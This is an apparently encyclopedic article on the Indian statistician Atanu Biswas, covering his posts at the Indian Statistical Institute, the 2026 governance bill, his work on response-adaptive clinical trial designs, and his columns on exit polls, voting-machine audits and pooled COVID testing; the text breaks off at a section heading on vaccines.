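# Atanu Biswas: statistician at the Indian Statistical Institute and newspaper columnist

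## Education and posts at the Indian Statistical Institute

Atanu Biswas is an Indian statistician and a professor in the Applied Statistics Unit of the Indian Statistical Institute (ISI) in Kolkata. Other statisticians know him mainly for his work on clinical trials in which the assignment of treatments changes as results come in. Since at least 2018 he has also written opinion columns for Indian newspapers, at first mostly on polls, surveys and the pandemic and, from 2023, often on artificial intelligence.

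### The institute

ISI is a research and teaching institute with about 240 faculty and 1,500 students. Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, a physics professor at Presidency College in Calcutta (now Kolkata) who had taken up statistical methods in the 1920s, founded it in December 1931. It began in a room at the college. According to its *Annual Report 2024-25*, the institute registered in April 1932 as a non-government, non-profit learned society and is still a registered society. Its early projects included sample surveys of crop yields and a study of the after-effects of the Bengal famine. In 1954 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru asked Mahalanobis and ISI to draft India's Second Five-Year Plan. In 1959 Parliament passed an act that made ISI an "institution of national importance" and let it award degrees in statistics. A 1995 amendment added mathematics, quantitative economics, computer science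 and related subjects.

The institute groups its researchers into units and the units into divisions. The Applied Statistics Unit in Kolkata belongs to the Statistical Sciences Division, which was called the Applied Statistics Division until ISI recently restructured and renamed it. The Bangalore and Chennai centres also have Applied Statistics Units. Applied statistics, broadly, develops methods for particular kinds of data and puts them to use, in medicine for example. ISI has a separate division for theoretical statistics and mathematics, but applied and theoretical work overlap. In June 2009, Biswas listed research interests on his ISI page that included trial design, survival analysis (the study of the time until an event such as death or relapse) and distribution theory, which is highly theoretical.

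### The 2026 bill

The government wants to end ISI's existence as a society. In late July 2026 it listed a bill for the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, and the statistics minister, Rao Indrajit Singh, introduced it on 3 August. The bill would repeal the 1959 act and make ISI a statutory body corporate, a legal person created by an act of Parliament. A Board of Governors accountable to the central government would run the institute, and the President of India would be its Visitor (The Pioneer, *Bill to provide statutory framework to Indian Statistical Institute*, 2026). All full-time professors, including Biswas, would sit on an Academic Council under the director. The government's stated reason for the bill is that the 1959 act contains too little about governance, finance and accountability. The bill would also widen the legal definition of statistical sciences to cover data science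 and AI, and let ISI open campuses and incubate startups (ANI, *Indian Statistical Institute Bill 2026 Introduced in Lok Sabha for Modern Era*, 2026).

A photograph in Hindustan Times' *Govt introduces Bill to overhaul Indian Statistical Institute governance* (2026) shows faculty, students and non-teaching staff marching in protest at the Kolkata headquarters on the day the government introduced the bill. They objected that it would bring ISI under greater government control, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre, Faculty Clash Over Governance Changes at Indian Statistical Institute* (2026). Four winners of the Bhatnagar Prize, a leading Indian science award, raised similar objections in a joint letter to the minister. Bartaman Patrika's *আইএসআই বিল* (2026) names the four, all of whom teach at ISI or have had ties to its faculty. Biswas is not among them, and his own view of the bill is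 undocumented.

Much of the argument is over who governs ISI. Its council has 33 members, including elected representatives of its teaching and non-teaching staff. The bill would replace the council with a board of 11. Sanjeev Sanyal, of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council, defended the change at a committee hearing on 13 November (Nair 2026, *Opposition challenges Centre's plan to replace ISI's 33-member council with 11-member board*). He argued that taxpayers fund ISI while a society of 1,200 members governs it, and that only five of the 33 council members come from the government. He also cited two official reviews that proposed councils with a majority of outsiders, one of 12 members in 1983 and one of 19 in 2021.

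Those reviews support a smaller council with more outside members, but they offer weaker support for a board that answers to the government, which is what critics object to most. Sougata Roy, an opposition member of Parliament, told the same hearing that the bill would concentrate power in the statistics ministry. Suman Bery, a former vice-chairperson of the government think tank NITI Aayog, worried that a board with such wide powers could make it harder to attract and keep a top director.

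The bill has not become law. The Speaker of the Lok Sabha sent it to Parliament's Standing Committee on Finance, which was given three months to report. The committee first considered it on 9 September, and people familiar with that meeting already expected the review to take longer than three months, according to The Pioneer's *Several MPs raise concerns over Indian Statistical Institute Bill* (2026). The committee was still hearing witnesses in mid-November.

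### Doctorate

Biswas took his doctorate in the Department of Statistics at the University of Calcutta. Uttam Bandyopadhyay supervised his thesis, *Some sequential type nonparametrics in clinical trials* (1996). Sequential methods analyse data as they arrive instead of waiting for a fixed number of observations. Nonparametric methods do not assume that the data follow a particular distribution, such as the bell curve.

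The Atanu Biswas named in the national thesis repository is almost certainly the statistician at the Indian Statistical Institute, though the entry gives only a name, and the name is not rare in Kolkata. The selected papers on his institute page repeatedly list Bandyopadhyay as co-author from 1999 onwards. One of their joint papers, from 2003, is on nonparametric group sequential designs in clinical trials, which is nearly the title of the thesis.

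His bachelor's and master's degrees are undocumented, and so is the period from when he finished his thesis in 1996 to his first recorded post in 1998.

### Ranks at ISI

The sources disagree about when Biswas became a full professor. His profile in Vidwan, a national database of Indian researchers, is titled *Prof Atanu Biswas* and lists two posts, both in the Applied Statistics Unit. He was professor from August 1998 to June 2014 and has been professor (HAG), or "higher administrative grade", a senior pay grade, since July 2014. Read literally, these dates make him a full professor two years after his doctorate.

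A government notice from eleven years later contradicts that. The Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Prof.C.R.Rao award 2008-09* (2009) calls him an associate professor in June 2009. But Biswas gave his own title as professor in *Homepage of Professor Atanu Biswas*, which he last updated on 20 June 2009, nine days before the award ceremony.

Vidwan has most likely merged several ranks into one line, omitting the junior grades but keeping the date of joining. Vidwan's *Ayanendranath Basu*, the entry for one of his ISI colleagues, follows the same pattern, with a doctorate in 1991, then "professor" from August 1995 to June 2012, then professor (HAG). ISI may have appointed both men full professors within a few years of their doctorates, but that seems less likely. Two entries are thin evidence, and a staff list from around 2000 would be a better way to settle the matter.

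The mismatch within June 2009 is smaller and has at least two innocent explanations. The award was for 2008-09, so the ministry may have copied his rank from a nomination that predated a promotion, or he may have used "professor" loosely, as many university teachers do. Either way, all the sources fit a chronology in which Biswas joined ISI in August 1998, at an unrecorded rank, and was an associate professor by about 2008 or 2009. He was a full professor by June 2014, and perhaps five years earlier. He has held the higher grade since July 2014.

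### Awards

Biswas's awards page at the Indian Statistical Institute (ISI) lists two awards. The first is the M. N. Murthy Award for 2000-01, which ISI gives for research in applied statistics. He won it within about three years of joining the institute.

The second is the national award for young statisticians for 2008-09, which honours C. R. Rao. Rao trained and worked at ISI, and two standard results in statistics, the Cramér-Rao bound and the Rao-Blackwell theorem, bear his name. The statistics ministry gives the award, which came with a citation and 1 lakh rupees (100,000). The ministry scheduled the ceremony for 29 June 2009 in New Delhi. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had declared that date, Mahalanobis's birthday, National Statistics Day in December 2006. The announcement does not identify the work that earned Biswas the prize.

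Biswas received one honour from his employer, ISI, and the other from the ministry responsible for it. The Rao award is still the more significant, because it is a national prize that statisticians outside ISI could also win.

### Doctoral students

According to his student list at the Indian Statistical Institute (ISI), by June 2009 Biswas had helped supervise two completed doctorates at the University of Calcutta and was supervising a third student at ISI. All three students worked on clinical trials.

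Rahul Bhattacharya wrote on statistical inference from trials with adaptive allocation, where the results so far influence which treatment the next patient gets. Shirsendu Mukherjee applied adaptive methods to crossover trials, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn. Buddhananda Banerjee, the student at ISI, was working on surrogate responses, early measurements that stand in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival.

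The university's records differ slightly from Biswas's account of the first two doctorates. Its repository lists Bandyopadhyay, who had also supervised Biswas, as the only supervisor of Bhattacharya's thesis, *Contributions to adaptive allocation based inferential results*, and Mukherjee's, *Contributions to adaptive crossover design*. It gives completion dates of 2006 and 2008, while Biswas dates the degrees to 2008 and January 2009. These dates probably do not conflict, since a university can take a year or more to examine a thesis and confer the degree. Biswas calls himself only a co-supervisor, and he published with both students. He wrote a 2007 paper on adaptive crossover designs with Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee, and a book chapter on adaptive designs in late-stage trials with Bandyopadhyay and Bhattacharya. He therefore seems to have had a real part in both doctorates, even if Bandyopadhyay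 was formally responsible for them.

Bhattacharya is now at Calcutta University and Banerjee at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur. Vidwan lists both among Biswas's co-authors. Biswas's list of his students stops in June 2009, so it omits anyone he has supervised since.

### Publication counts

In June 2009 Biswas said he had more than 100 research papers. The 2026 copy of his Vidwan profile shows 165 articles. If both figures are right, he published around eight papers a year in the thirteen years after his thesis and no more than about four a year since. The drop may partly reflect different counting methods, because Biswas counted his own papers and Vidwan counts whatever its feeds pick up. The profile's counter wrongly shows zero books, for example, although the same page lists one, *Statistical Advances in the Biomedical Sciences*, by Biswas and three colleagues.

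Vidwan lists 1,333 citations and an h-index of 18 for Biswas from Scopus, a commercial index of journals. It also lists 1,072 citations and an h-index of 16 from Crossref, a registry through which publishers link their references. The figures differ because the two services cover different sets of publications.

The h-index is meant to combine the number of a researcher's papers and their influence in a single figure. It is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the papers have at least *h* citations each. Biswas's index of 18 therefore means that 18 of his papers have at least 18 citations each, or at least 18 × 18 = 324 in total. The index does not show how many more citations those papers have, so it depends much more on a steady run of moderately cited work than on a single famous paper. Basu, the colleague with the similar Vidwan entry, has 2,772 Scopus citations, more than twice as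 many as Biswas, but an h-index of 20.

Anyone who redoes these counts by searching for his name will also find papers by another Atanu Biswas, a professor of neurology at the Institute of Post Graduate Medical Education and Research in Kolkata. The statistician writes about clinical trials, so a medical title is not enough to tell their papers apart. Most of the co-authors Vidwan lists for the statistician are at statistics departments and management schools, which suggests that the database has largely kept the two men separate. One co-author is from the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, which could reflect a collaboration between the statistician and a doctor, or a stray paper by the neurologist.

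## Research on clinical trials and categorical data

Much of Biswas's research concerns which treatment the next patient in a clinical trial should get when results from earlier patients are already available.

### Why trials randomise

If doctors chose who got a new drug, they might give it to the patients they thought most likely to recover, and the drug would look better than it is. Random assignment removes that choice. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that it makes the treatment groups comparable and justifies the statistical tests at the end. Most trials fix each patient's chance of getting each treatment in advance, often at one half when there are two treatments.

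Assigning patients to treatments with fixed chances becomes uncomfortable once one treatment starts to do badly. Suppose that, midway through a trial, 70% of patients have recovered on treatment A and 40% on treatment B. The trial continues because the gap could still be luck, but half of the remaining patients will get B, which few doctors would pick for themselves.

One remedy is a group sequential design, in which researchers check the results at planned points and stop the trial early if the difference between treatments is convincing. The other is a response-adaptive design, in which they change patients' chances of receiving each treatment as results come in. William Thompson proposed the first response-adaptive design in 1933.

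### The randomised play-the-winner rule

Herbert Robbins in 1952 and Marvin Zelen in 1969 proposed a simple adaptive rule called play-the-winner. The next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. But a doctor who knows the last result also knows the next assignment, so the bias that randomisation was meant to remove can return.

In 1978, L. J. Wei and S. Durham reintroduced chance into treatment assignment with their randomised play-the-winner rule. The rule uses an urn that starts with one ball for treatment A and one for treatment B. For each new patient, researchers draw a ball, give the patient that treatment and return the ball. They then add a ball for the same treatment if it succeeds, or for the other treatment if it fails.

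The urn drifts towards the better treatment, but it does not run away to 100%. Let *q*A and *q*B be the failure rates and *x* the share of A balls in the long run. The next added ball is an A ball if the patient gets A and recovers, which has probability *x*(1 − *q*A), or gets B and fails, which has probability (1 − *x*)*q*B. The share settles when these two add up to *x* itself, so *xq*A = (1 − *x*)*q*B, and therefore

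*x* = *q*B / (*q*A + *q*B).

With failure rates of 0.3 on A and 0.6 on B, A's share of patients is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Of 300 patients, about 200 get A and 100 get B, with 60 failures on each treatment. The total is 120 failures, compared with 135 if each treatment had gone to 150 patients.

The formula works well in trials of realistic size. Robertson and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials of 200 patients, with success rates of 25% and 35% for the two treatments. The formula predicts that the better treatment will get about 14 more patients than the worse one, and the simulated average was 14. But the urn produced only 61 successes on average, compared with 60 under equal allocation. Thompson's method produced 65, but it had a 14% chance of a sizeable imbalance in favour of the worse treatment, compared with about 1% for the urn.

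### What Biswas added

Wei and Durham's urn gives every success equal weight. But a mildly ill patient's recovery is weaker evidence for a treatment than a gravely ill patient's, so a run of mild cases can skew the urn toward a treatment without good evidence for it. In 1999 Biswas and Bandyopadhyay, his former supervisor, published a version that allows for prognostic factors, which are patient characteristics, such as age, that affect the outcome whatever the treatment. It handles factors with several classes, but the outcome must still be either a success or a failure.

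Many outcomes are measurements, such as blood pressure or a depression score. Bandyopadhyay and Biswas (2001), in *Adaptive designs for normal responses with prognostic factors*, moved to outcomes of this kind. They estimated the difference between the treatments from a regression that adjusts for prognostic factors, then turned the estimate into a probability. Atkinson and Biswas (2017), in *Optimal response and covariate-adaptive biased-coin designs for clinical trials*, give the formula. The next patient gets A with probability

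Φ(estimated difference / *T*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *T* is a constant that the designers choose. If the treatments look equal, the probability is 0.5. If A is ahead by 1 and *T* = 2, it is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. A lead of 2 raises it to 0.84. A larger *T* makes the design more cautious.

This rule uses the prognostic factors of past patients to estimate the difference, but it ignores those of the patient now waiting. By chance, A could end up with most of the older patients. Biswas took up this problem with Anthony Atkinson of the London School of Economics, who had worked since 1982 on biased-coin designs. These are randomised designs that load the coin towards whichever treatment would improve the balance of the trial. In two papers of 2005, one of them *Adaptive biased coin designs for skewing the allocation proportion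 in clinical trials*, Atkinson and Biswas combined the two ideas. They multiplied the target probability for each treatment by

(1 + *d*)^(1/*γ*),

where *d* measures how much the trial would learn from giving this particular patient that treatment, and *γ* sets how strongly balance counts. They then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

For example, if the target for A is 0.69, *γ* is 0.1, and *d* is 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, the patient's chance of getting A falls to 0.60. The values of *d* shrink as the trial grows, so the correction matters most early, when groups are small and can easily become unbalanced.

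Atkinson and Biswas later found a weakness in the 2001 formula. Its target allocation changes with the estimated difference between treatments, which fluctuates early in a trial. With Luc Pronzato, they proposed a steadier rule that aims to assign a fixed share of patients, such as 80%, to whichever treatment is ahead, regardless of the size of its lead. Atkinson and Biswas compared the two approaches in 2017 using simulations in which each patient gave four correlated readings. In one set of trials with 192 patients, the design based on the 2001 formula lost information equivalent to about nine patients, and the fixed-share design lost about five. They still recommend the older formula when doctors want the share of patients given the leading treatment to increase with the size of its lead.

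In 2004, Biswas and J. N. K. Rao, a survey statistician (not the C. R. Rao of Biswas's award), studied adaptive allocation in trials with missing responses. They replaced each missing response with an estimate and assumed that whether a response is missing depends only on data the trial recorded. According to Robertson and colleagues, the pattern of missing data under that assumption affected neither the average share of patients on each treatment nor its spread. The result depends heavily on the assumption, which fails if, for example, patients drop out because they feel worse and nobody records that they felt worse.

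Much of this work went into *Randomised Response-Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials* (Atkinson and Biswas, 2014), a 340-page book with separate chapters on binary, continuous and longitudinal responses, and one on the controversies.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to adaptive designs is that they lose statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a difference between treatments when there is one, because groups of unequal size usually give a less precise comparison. The table shows the size of the effect for the example with failure rates of 0.3 and 0.6. It also includes an allocation that William Rosenberger and colleagues derived in 2001 to minimise failures at a given precision. This allocation gives A a share of √*p*A/(√*p*A + √*p*B), where *p* is the success rate.

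| Allocation | Share on A | Failures among 300 patients | Patients needed to match the precision of 300 split equally | Failures in a trial of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 135 | 300 | 135 |
| Rosenberger | 57% | 129 | 309 | 133 |
| Play-the-winner urn | 67% | 120 | 345 | 138 |

An urn trial large enough to be as precise as the equal trial has more failures, but its 45 extra patients would have needed treatment anyway. If they had all received A after an equal trial of 300, the same 345 people would have had about 149 failures, compared with 138 with the urn. The urn can therefore still lead to fewer failures when patients outside the trial are also counted.

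These sums leave out chance variation in the split, which also reduces power. Feifang Hu and Rosenberger showed that, for a given target share, power falls as the split varies more from trial to trial, and *Efficient Doubly Adaptive Biased Coin Designs for Multiple Treatments* (2026) starts from this result. The loss can be negligible. In three-treatment simulations in *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026), two designs with the same equal target had power of 0.704 and 0.706, although the variance of their splits differed more than tenfold.

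Biswas's best evidence on the drawbacks of adaptive allocation comes from an 88-patient trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine. The original investigators used a form of the urn rule, which put 45 patients on the drug and 43 on the control. In *Covariate-Balanced Response-Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2011), Atkinson, Biswas and Pronzato re-ran the trial in simulation with a target of 75% of patients on the better treatment. On average, 63.5 patients got fluoxetine, 18.5 more than in the real trial. The average test statistic fell from 2.56 under equal allocation to 2.27, still above the significance threshold of 1.96.

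They call the loss of power negligible, which seems to understate it. If the test statistic is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1 around its mean, the chance of a significant result drops from about 73% to 62%. The simulation also assumes that the drug's true effect equals the trial's estimate. A hospital might still accept that loss of power for the sake of 18 patients.

A second objection is that the patient population may change during the trial. If later patients are healthier than earlier ones, and more of them are assigned to treatment A, that treatment will look better than it is. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of 100-patient trials in which the treatments were equally good but success rates rose by 24 percentage points over the trial. A design that strongly favours the apparently better treatment declared a false difference almost 25% of the time, instead of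 the intended 5%. With the Rosenberger allocation, the rate stayed just above 5%.

Biswas's designs offer some protection against changes during a trial, because they adjust for the prognostic factors that the trial records. They cannot adjust for an unmeasured change, such as better nursing. Statisticians can instead compare patients only with others who joined at about the same time, or re-run the random assignment many times on a computer to see how often chance alone would produce the result. Both methods can reduce statistical power.

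Critics of adaptive allocation most often cite a 1985 trial in newborns with severe breathing failure. Robert Bartlett and colleagues used the randomised play-the-winner rule to compare conventional care with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Eleven babies got ECMO and survived, and the only baby on conventional care died. One patient provides almost no evidence of how well conventional care works. Even if the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the 12 babies was bound to die, there would be a 1 in 12 chance that it was the baby on conventional care, ignoring the adaptive design. Other researchers later ran a second trial with fixed randomisation, and for about 20 years few trials used adaptive allocation.

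The ECMO trial is a strong argument against starting a tiny trial with two balls in an urn, but a weaker one against adaptive designs in general. The fluoxetine investigators began with a period that guaranteed enough control patients. Atkinson and colleagues set a minimum number of patients per treatment that grows with the square root of the trial's size, so each treatment gets at least ten of the first 100 patients.

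Another long-standing concern is that doctors can guess which treatment the next patient will get. If 80% of patients are assigned to the leading treatment, a doctor who always guesses that treatment will be right 80% of the time. Trials can limit this by keeping interim results from the doctors, which requires an independent statistician and more money.

By 2025-26 regulators were willing to consider these designs, but cautiously. The International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators, published a draft guideline in June 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). In it, regulators accept that adaptive randomisation may spare some patients a worse treatment, but they consider drift perhaps the most serious concern. They expect sponsors to justify the method and show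 that it controls false positives. They suggest changing the allocation only once or a few times during a trial, which does not suit an urn that changes after every patient. They also discourage the original, non-random play-the-winner rule. According to RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20*, drug companies welcomed a common standard but said they would have to do more to justify an adaptive design than an ordinary one.

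Statisticians are still working on the weaknesses of response-adaptive randomisation. *A computational method for type I error rate control in power-maximizing response-adaptive randomization* (2025) describes a design that controls false positives and, with 250 patients, has power comparable to equal allocation. But the best-known recent trials with adaptive randomisation, such as I-SPY 2 in breast cancer, use Bayesian methods descended from Thompson's. Biswas's formulas seem to have had more influence on other statisticians than on how large trials are run.

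### Categorical and longitudinal data

Biswas's other main line of work deals with categorical and longitudinal data, which ordinary regression handles badly. Categorical data fall into classes, such as mild, moderate and severe. Longitudinal data are repeated observations of the same people over time. The danger is treating the classes as more numerical, or the repeated observations as more independent, than they are.

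His 2002 paper with K. Das reanalyses data from a Wisconsin study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Each person has two ordered grades, one per eye. Because a person's two eyes tend to be alike, treating the grades as independent would overstate the precision of the results. Biswas and Das modelled the two grades jointly by Bayesian methods. He also worked with ordered grades in more recent trial designs, including one with Rahul Bhattacharya and Soumyadeep Das for trials with several treatments.

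Urn designs are also harder to use when each patient's outcome is measured repeatedly. In a trial of pulsed electromagnetic field therapy, investigators followed each patient for about 16 weeks. If the urn were updated only with final results, many patients would enter before the first update. In 2004, Biswas and Anup Dewanji, a colleague at ISI, published a play-the-winner design for repeated yes-or-no outcomes, in this case whether the condition had recurred. Atkinson and Biswas describe it as a simple extension of Wei and Durham's rule. It left out prognostic factors and the trial's more complicated measurements.

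With Peter Song of the University of Michigan, Biswas studied long series of categorical data. Standard time series models predict the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, but categories such as "quiet sleep" and "active sleep" can't be added. Biswas and Song (2009), in *Discrete-valued ARMA processes*, solved this by mixing probabilities, using an operator that Geoffrey Pegram had introduced in 1980. In the simplest version, the series keeps its current state with probability *φ*. Otherwise it draws a state at random according to the overall frequencies, and may draw the same one again. If *φ* = 0.6 and the current state has frequency 0.3, the chance of being in the same state at the next step is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

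They fitted the model to 119 minutes of a baby's sleep, classified each minute into one of six categories. They estimated *φ* at 0.873, and one form of quiet sleep took up 40% of the time. A baby in that state therefore has a 92% chance of being in it a minute later, and about a 71% chance five minutes later.

The model's simplicity depends on a strong assumption that when the series redraws, the old state has no influence on the new one. A baby leaving light sleep is no more likely to enter a neighbouring stage than the overall frequencies imply, and a single *φ* makes every state equally likely to carry over without a redraw. The model would be a poor description of a disease that moves step by step from mild to severe.

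The gain is less clear for counts, which older models could already handle. Biswas and Song tested their model on the daily number of computer hardware faults at ISI over 260 working days in 2005. It scored slightly better than the standard alternative on a common measure of fit (489.24 against 489.40), but the difference is too small to prefer either. The method's main advance is that it also covers categorical data, which the alternative could not handle.

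Biswas returned to series of counts during the pandemic. Vidwan lists a paper that uses a model for whole-number counts to find change points in COVID-19 data, the dates on which a series starts to behave differently. Another, with five co-authors, uses interrupted time series analysis to examine how policy interventions affected India's daily COVID figures. This method projects the trend from before a measure and compares it with what happened afterwards. It can date a change fairly well, but it cannot easily separate the effect of a lockdown from the effects of anything else that changed in the same weeks, such as the number of people tested.

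## Columns on polls, surveys and the pandemic, from 2018

The earliest newspaper column now listed under Biswas's name appeared in Business Standard, an Indian financial daily, on 3 September 2018, when he had worked at ISI for about 20 years. The column, *Big data, bigger aspiration, little expertise*, was about the rush to use big data in industry, sport, health care and policymaking. He may have written earlier columns, because the newspaper's list omits some of his work, such as a column on exit polls from December 2018. His reasons for starting to write columns are undocumented.

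He has also written for The Tribune, a Chandigarh daily, which identifies him as a professor at ISI. The news site Rediff reprinted several of his Business Standard columns.

As of 24 November 2026, Business Standard still wrongly carried a biography of the Kolkata neurologist of the same name above Biswas's columns. The columns on voting machines, testing and vaccines end with a note that their author is a professor of statistics at ISI. Rediff also credits the ISI professor with the pieces it reprinted on bank ATMs, coffee shops and the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage. The mistake is probably recent, because a December 2025 copy of one page of the author list has no biography, while a February 2026 copy of another page has the neurologist's.

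Biswas also writes on subjects far from statistics, including Durga Puja shopping, sporting handshakes, Tintin and Hemingway's Pamplona.

### Polls and unreliable data

Exit pollsters ask people how they voted as they leave the polling station. In *A modern-day comedy of errors*, a December 2018 column, Biswas argued that Indian exit polls often fail because pollsters do not sample voters in the poorest areas or in the parties' core support bases.

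A bigger sample narrows a poll's margin of error but doesn't correct for the voters it misses. Suppose a party wins 60% of the vote in the poorest areas, which hold a fifth of all voters, and 40% elsewhere. Its true share is 44%. A poll that skips the poorest areas will put it at about 40%, and with 10,000 respondents the pollster will report a margin of error of only one point, even though the estimate is about four points too low.

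The explanation is plausible but hard to check, because pollsters seldom reveal their methods, according to The India Forum's *Why do Opinion Polls make Wrong Predictions?* (2021). Besides unrepresentative samples, pollsters face the problem of converting vote shares into seats. Each Indian constituency elects one member, so a small error in vote shares can change the predicted winner in many close contests. When exit polls failed again in June 2024, some pollsters insisted that their vote shares had been right, according to *What Exit Pollsters Can Learn From Empirical Social Science* (2024).

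Biswas wrote repeatedly about polls. In Business Standard, he asked in March 2019 whether an opinion poll could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, and in April 2021 he questioned the business of polling after political parties ran large newspaper advertisements in Assam. In The Tribune, he wrote about pollsters underestimating Donald Trump for a third time.

Bad data can also come from people who gain by distorting them. Biswas has retold a story about ISI statisticians who had to estimate how many refugees were living in a Delhi camp after the partition of India in 1947. They could not count the refugees, but they knew how much of each food the contractors claimed to have supplied, and could divide that by what one person normally eats. If the bills showed 6,000 kg of rice a day, for instance, and a person eats half a kilogram, there would be 12,000 refugees. If they showed 80 kg of salt, at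 10 grams each, there would be only 8,000. The salt figure was better because salt was so cheap that contractors had little to gain by overstating it, while rice was expensive.

### Checking the voting machines

Indian voters use electronic voting machines (EVMs). Each machine has a printer that shows the voter a paper slip and then stores it, so officials can check the machine's total against the slips. Before the 2019 general election, parties and the Election Commission disagreed about how many machines to check. In *Putting the EVM controversy to rest* (February 2019), Biswas argued that a small random sample would be enough. A cook similarly checks a pot of rice by stirring it and testing a few grains.

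If a share *p* of the machines is rigged, the chance that *n* randomly chosen machines all look fine is about

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

In Gujarat's 2017 state election, officials checked one polling station in each of 182 constituencies, only 0.36% of all stations, and found no discrepancy. If 2% of the machines had been rigged, the check would have caught at least one with probability 1 − 0.98^182, or 97.5%. The chance of detection depends on how many machines officials check and hardly at all on the percentage. The Press Information Bureau's official publication *General Election* contains the same argument against proposals to check between 10% and 50% of machines.

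Checking 99 machines in a constituency would have about a 95% chance of detecting 3% tampering, not the 99% Biswas states. Reaching 99% takes about 150 machines.

A national sample is good at finding tampering that is spread across the country, but it could easily miss rigging in only a few close seats. Critics therefore want auditors to define the "population" of machines more carefully, as DT Next's *Why a Credible VVPAT-based Audit of EVMs is Imperative* puts it (VVPAT is the paper trail). Biswas allowed for this problem by suggesting that officials could test each constituency separately, but they would have to check many machines to catch light tampering. To have a 95% chance of catching tampering with 0.5% of machines, they would have to check 534 per constituency, or 16% of them, according to a second article that the blogger mavrikhard quotes and credits to Biswas in *Are India's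 EVMs reliable?* (2019).

The second article also defends small samples by citing a national employment survey that, it says, covered 0.19% of Indian households. That figure comes from dividing the number of people surveyed by the number of households. The survey reached about 100,000 of 247 million households, or 0.04%, and this smaller share makes the argument stronger.

The Election Commission's expert committee treated the whole country as one population. Karandikar (2025), who sat on the committee, explains its reasoning in *Statistical validation of EVMs via VVPAT*. The committee assumed that anyone trying to change the national result would have to tamper with about 2% of all machines. This is reasonable for a national result, but it does not cover the theft of a single seat.

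In April 2019 the Supreme Court raised the number of polling booths checked in each assembly segment, a subdivision of a parliamentary constituency, from one to five. This meant checking 35 machines in most parliamentary constituencies and more than 20,000 nationwide. The 21 parties that brought the case had asked for a 50% check, according to Supreme Court Observer's *VVPAT*.

Karandikar says that every machine matched its slips. Biswas, writing in The Tribune after the election, says that eight did not, and that the differences came to only about 50 votes. Biswas's account is more likely to be right, because he also gives the size of the mismatches and the Election Commission's response to them. Strictly, eight mismatches would fail Karandikar's test, which required every machine to match. But eight of the 20,625 machines Biswas counts is 0.04%, far below the 0.25% that Karandikar wanted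 to rule out, so the machines still look reliable nationally.

In February, Biswas had hoped that a clean check would help voters keep trusting the machines. After the election he was less hopeful, and he used Bayes' theorem to explain why. The theorem is a rule for updating beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the data if that possibility is true, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

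His first example is a school that is equally likely to be for boys, for girls or mixed. Three randomly chosen pupils all turn out to be girls. A girls' school makes that certain, and a mixed school gives it a probability of 1/8, so the chance that this is a girls' school is 1/(1 + 1/8), or 89%. (Biswas gives 80%, another slip.)

He then imagines a voter who thinks it equally likely that 0%, 1%, 10% or 30% of a constituency's machines disagree with their slips. The chance that 35 machines all match is 100% if the mismatch rate is 0%, about 70% if it is 1%, 2.5% if it is 10% and almost zero if it is 30%. After a clean check, the voter should assign a probability of 58% to no mismatches, 41% to a 1% mismatch rate and 1.4% to a 10% rate. The check nearly rules out heavy tampering, but light tampering remains quite possible. A voter who began completely certain that some machines were rigged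 would not change their mind.

This example understates the evidence because it uses 35 machines and ignores all the others. If 1% of machines had been bad everywhere, the national check would have found about 200 mismatches, not eight. Reasonable doubt remains only about light tampering in a few places.

### Testing and counting cases

Test kits were scarce in the first months of the pandemic. In *Covid-19*, an April 2020 column, Biswas suggested mixing swabs from several people and testing the mixture, a method statisticians have known since the 1940s. If the mixture is negative, one test clears everyone in the group. If it is positive, each person is tested separately.

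At the time, 3.4% of India's tests were positive. A group of five then has a 0.966^5, or 84%, chance of containing no positives. For 100 people in 20 groups, the expected number of tests is

20 + 20 × 5 × 0.159 ≈ 36.

Groups of six need slightly fewer tests, about 354 per 1,000 people. The saving shrinks as infection spreads. When 10% of people test positive, the best group size is four, and 100 people need about 60 tests. Biswas warned that the method fails if negative swabs dilute a positive one so much that the mixture tests negative, and said that, as a statistician, he could not judge this.

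The 3.4% figure could not show how many Indians were infected, because most of the people tested were suspected cases. Estimating the number of infections requires a sample drawn from the whole population. In Business Standard on 9 May 2020, Biswas called for a cost-effective way to draw such a sample, and noted that some European countries had used simple random sampling, in which everyone has the same chance of selection.

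Cost is a serious obstacle to surveying a rare disease. According to *Use of the Demographic and Health Survey* (2020), a survey would need about 1,500 people if 1% of Indians were infected, 3,000 at 0.5% and just over 15,000 at 0.1%. Each sample would contain about 15 infected people, and the estimate would be very imprecise with far fewer. Biswas's two ideas would have worked well together, because at 0.1% infection, testing 15,000 people in groups of five would take about 3,100 tests instead of 15,000.

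Random testing is a poor way to find patients, however. The Centre for Policy Research's *Testing for the Coronavirus* recommends looking where infections are most likely, since even a million infected Indians would be only about 0.07% of the population. This is not an objection to using random samples for Biswas's purpose, which was to estimate how many cases there were.

False positives are a bigger worry for his proposal. If a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 200, a survey of 15,000 people would produce about 75 false positives alongside the 15 true positives. The survey's designers would have to know the error rate well enough to correct for it.

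### Vaccines: how soon, and for whom

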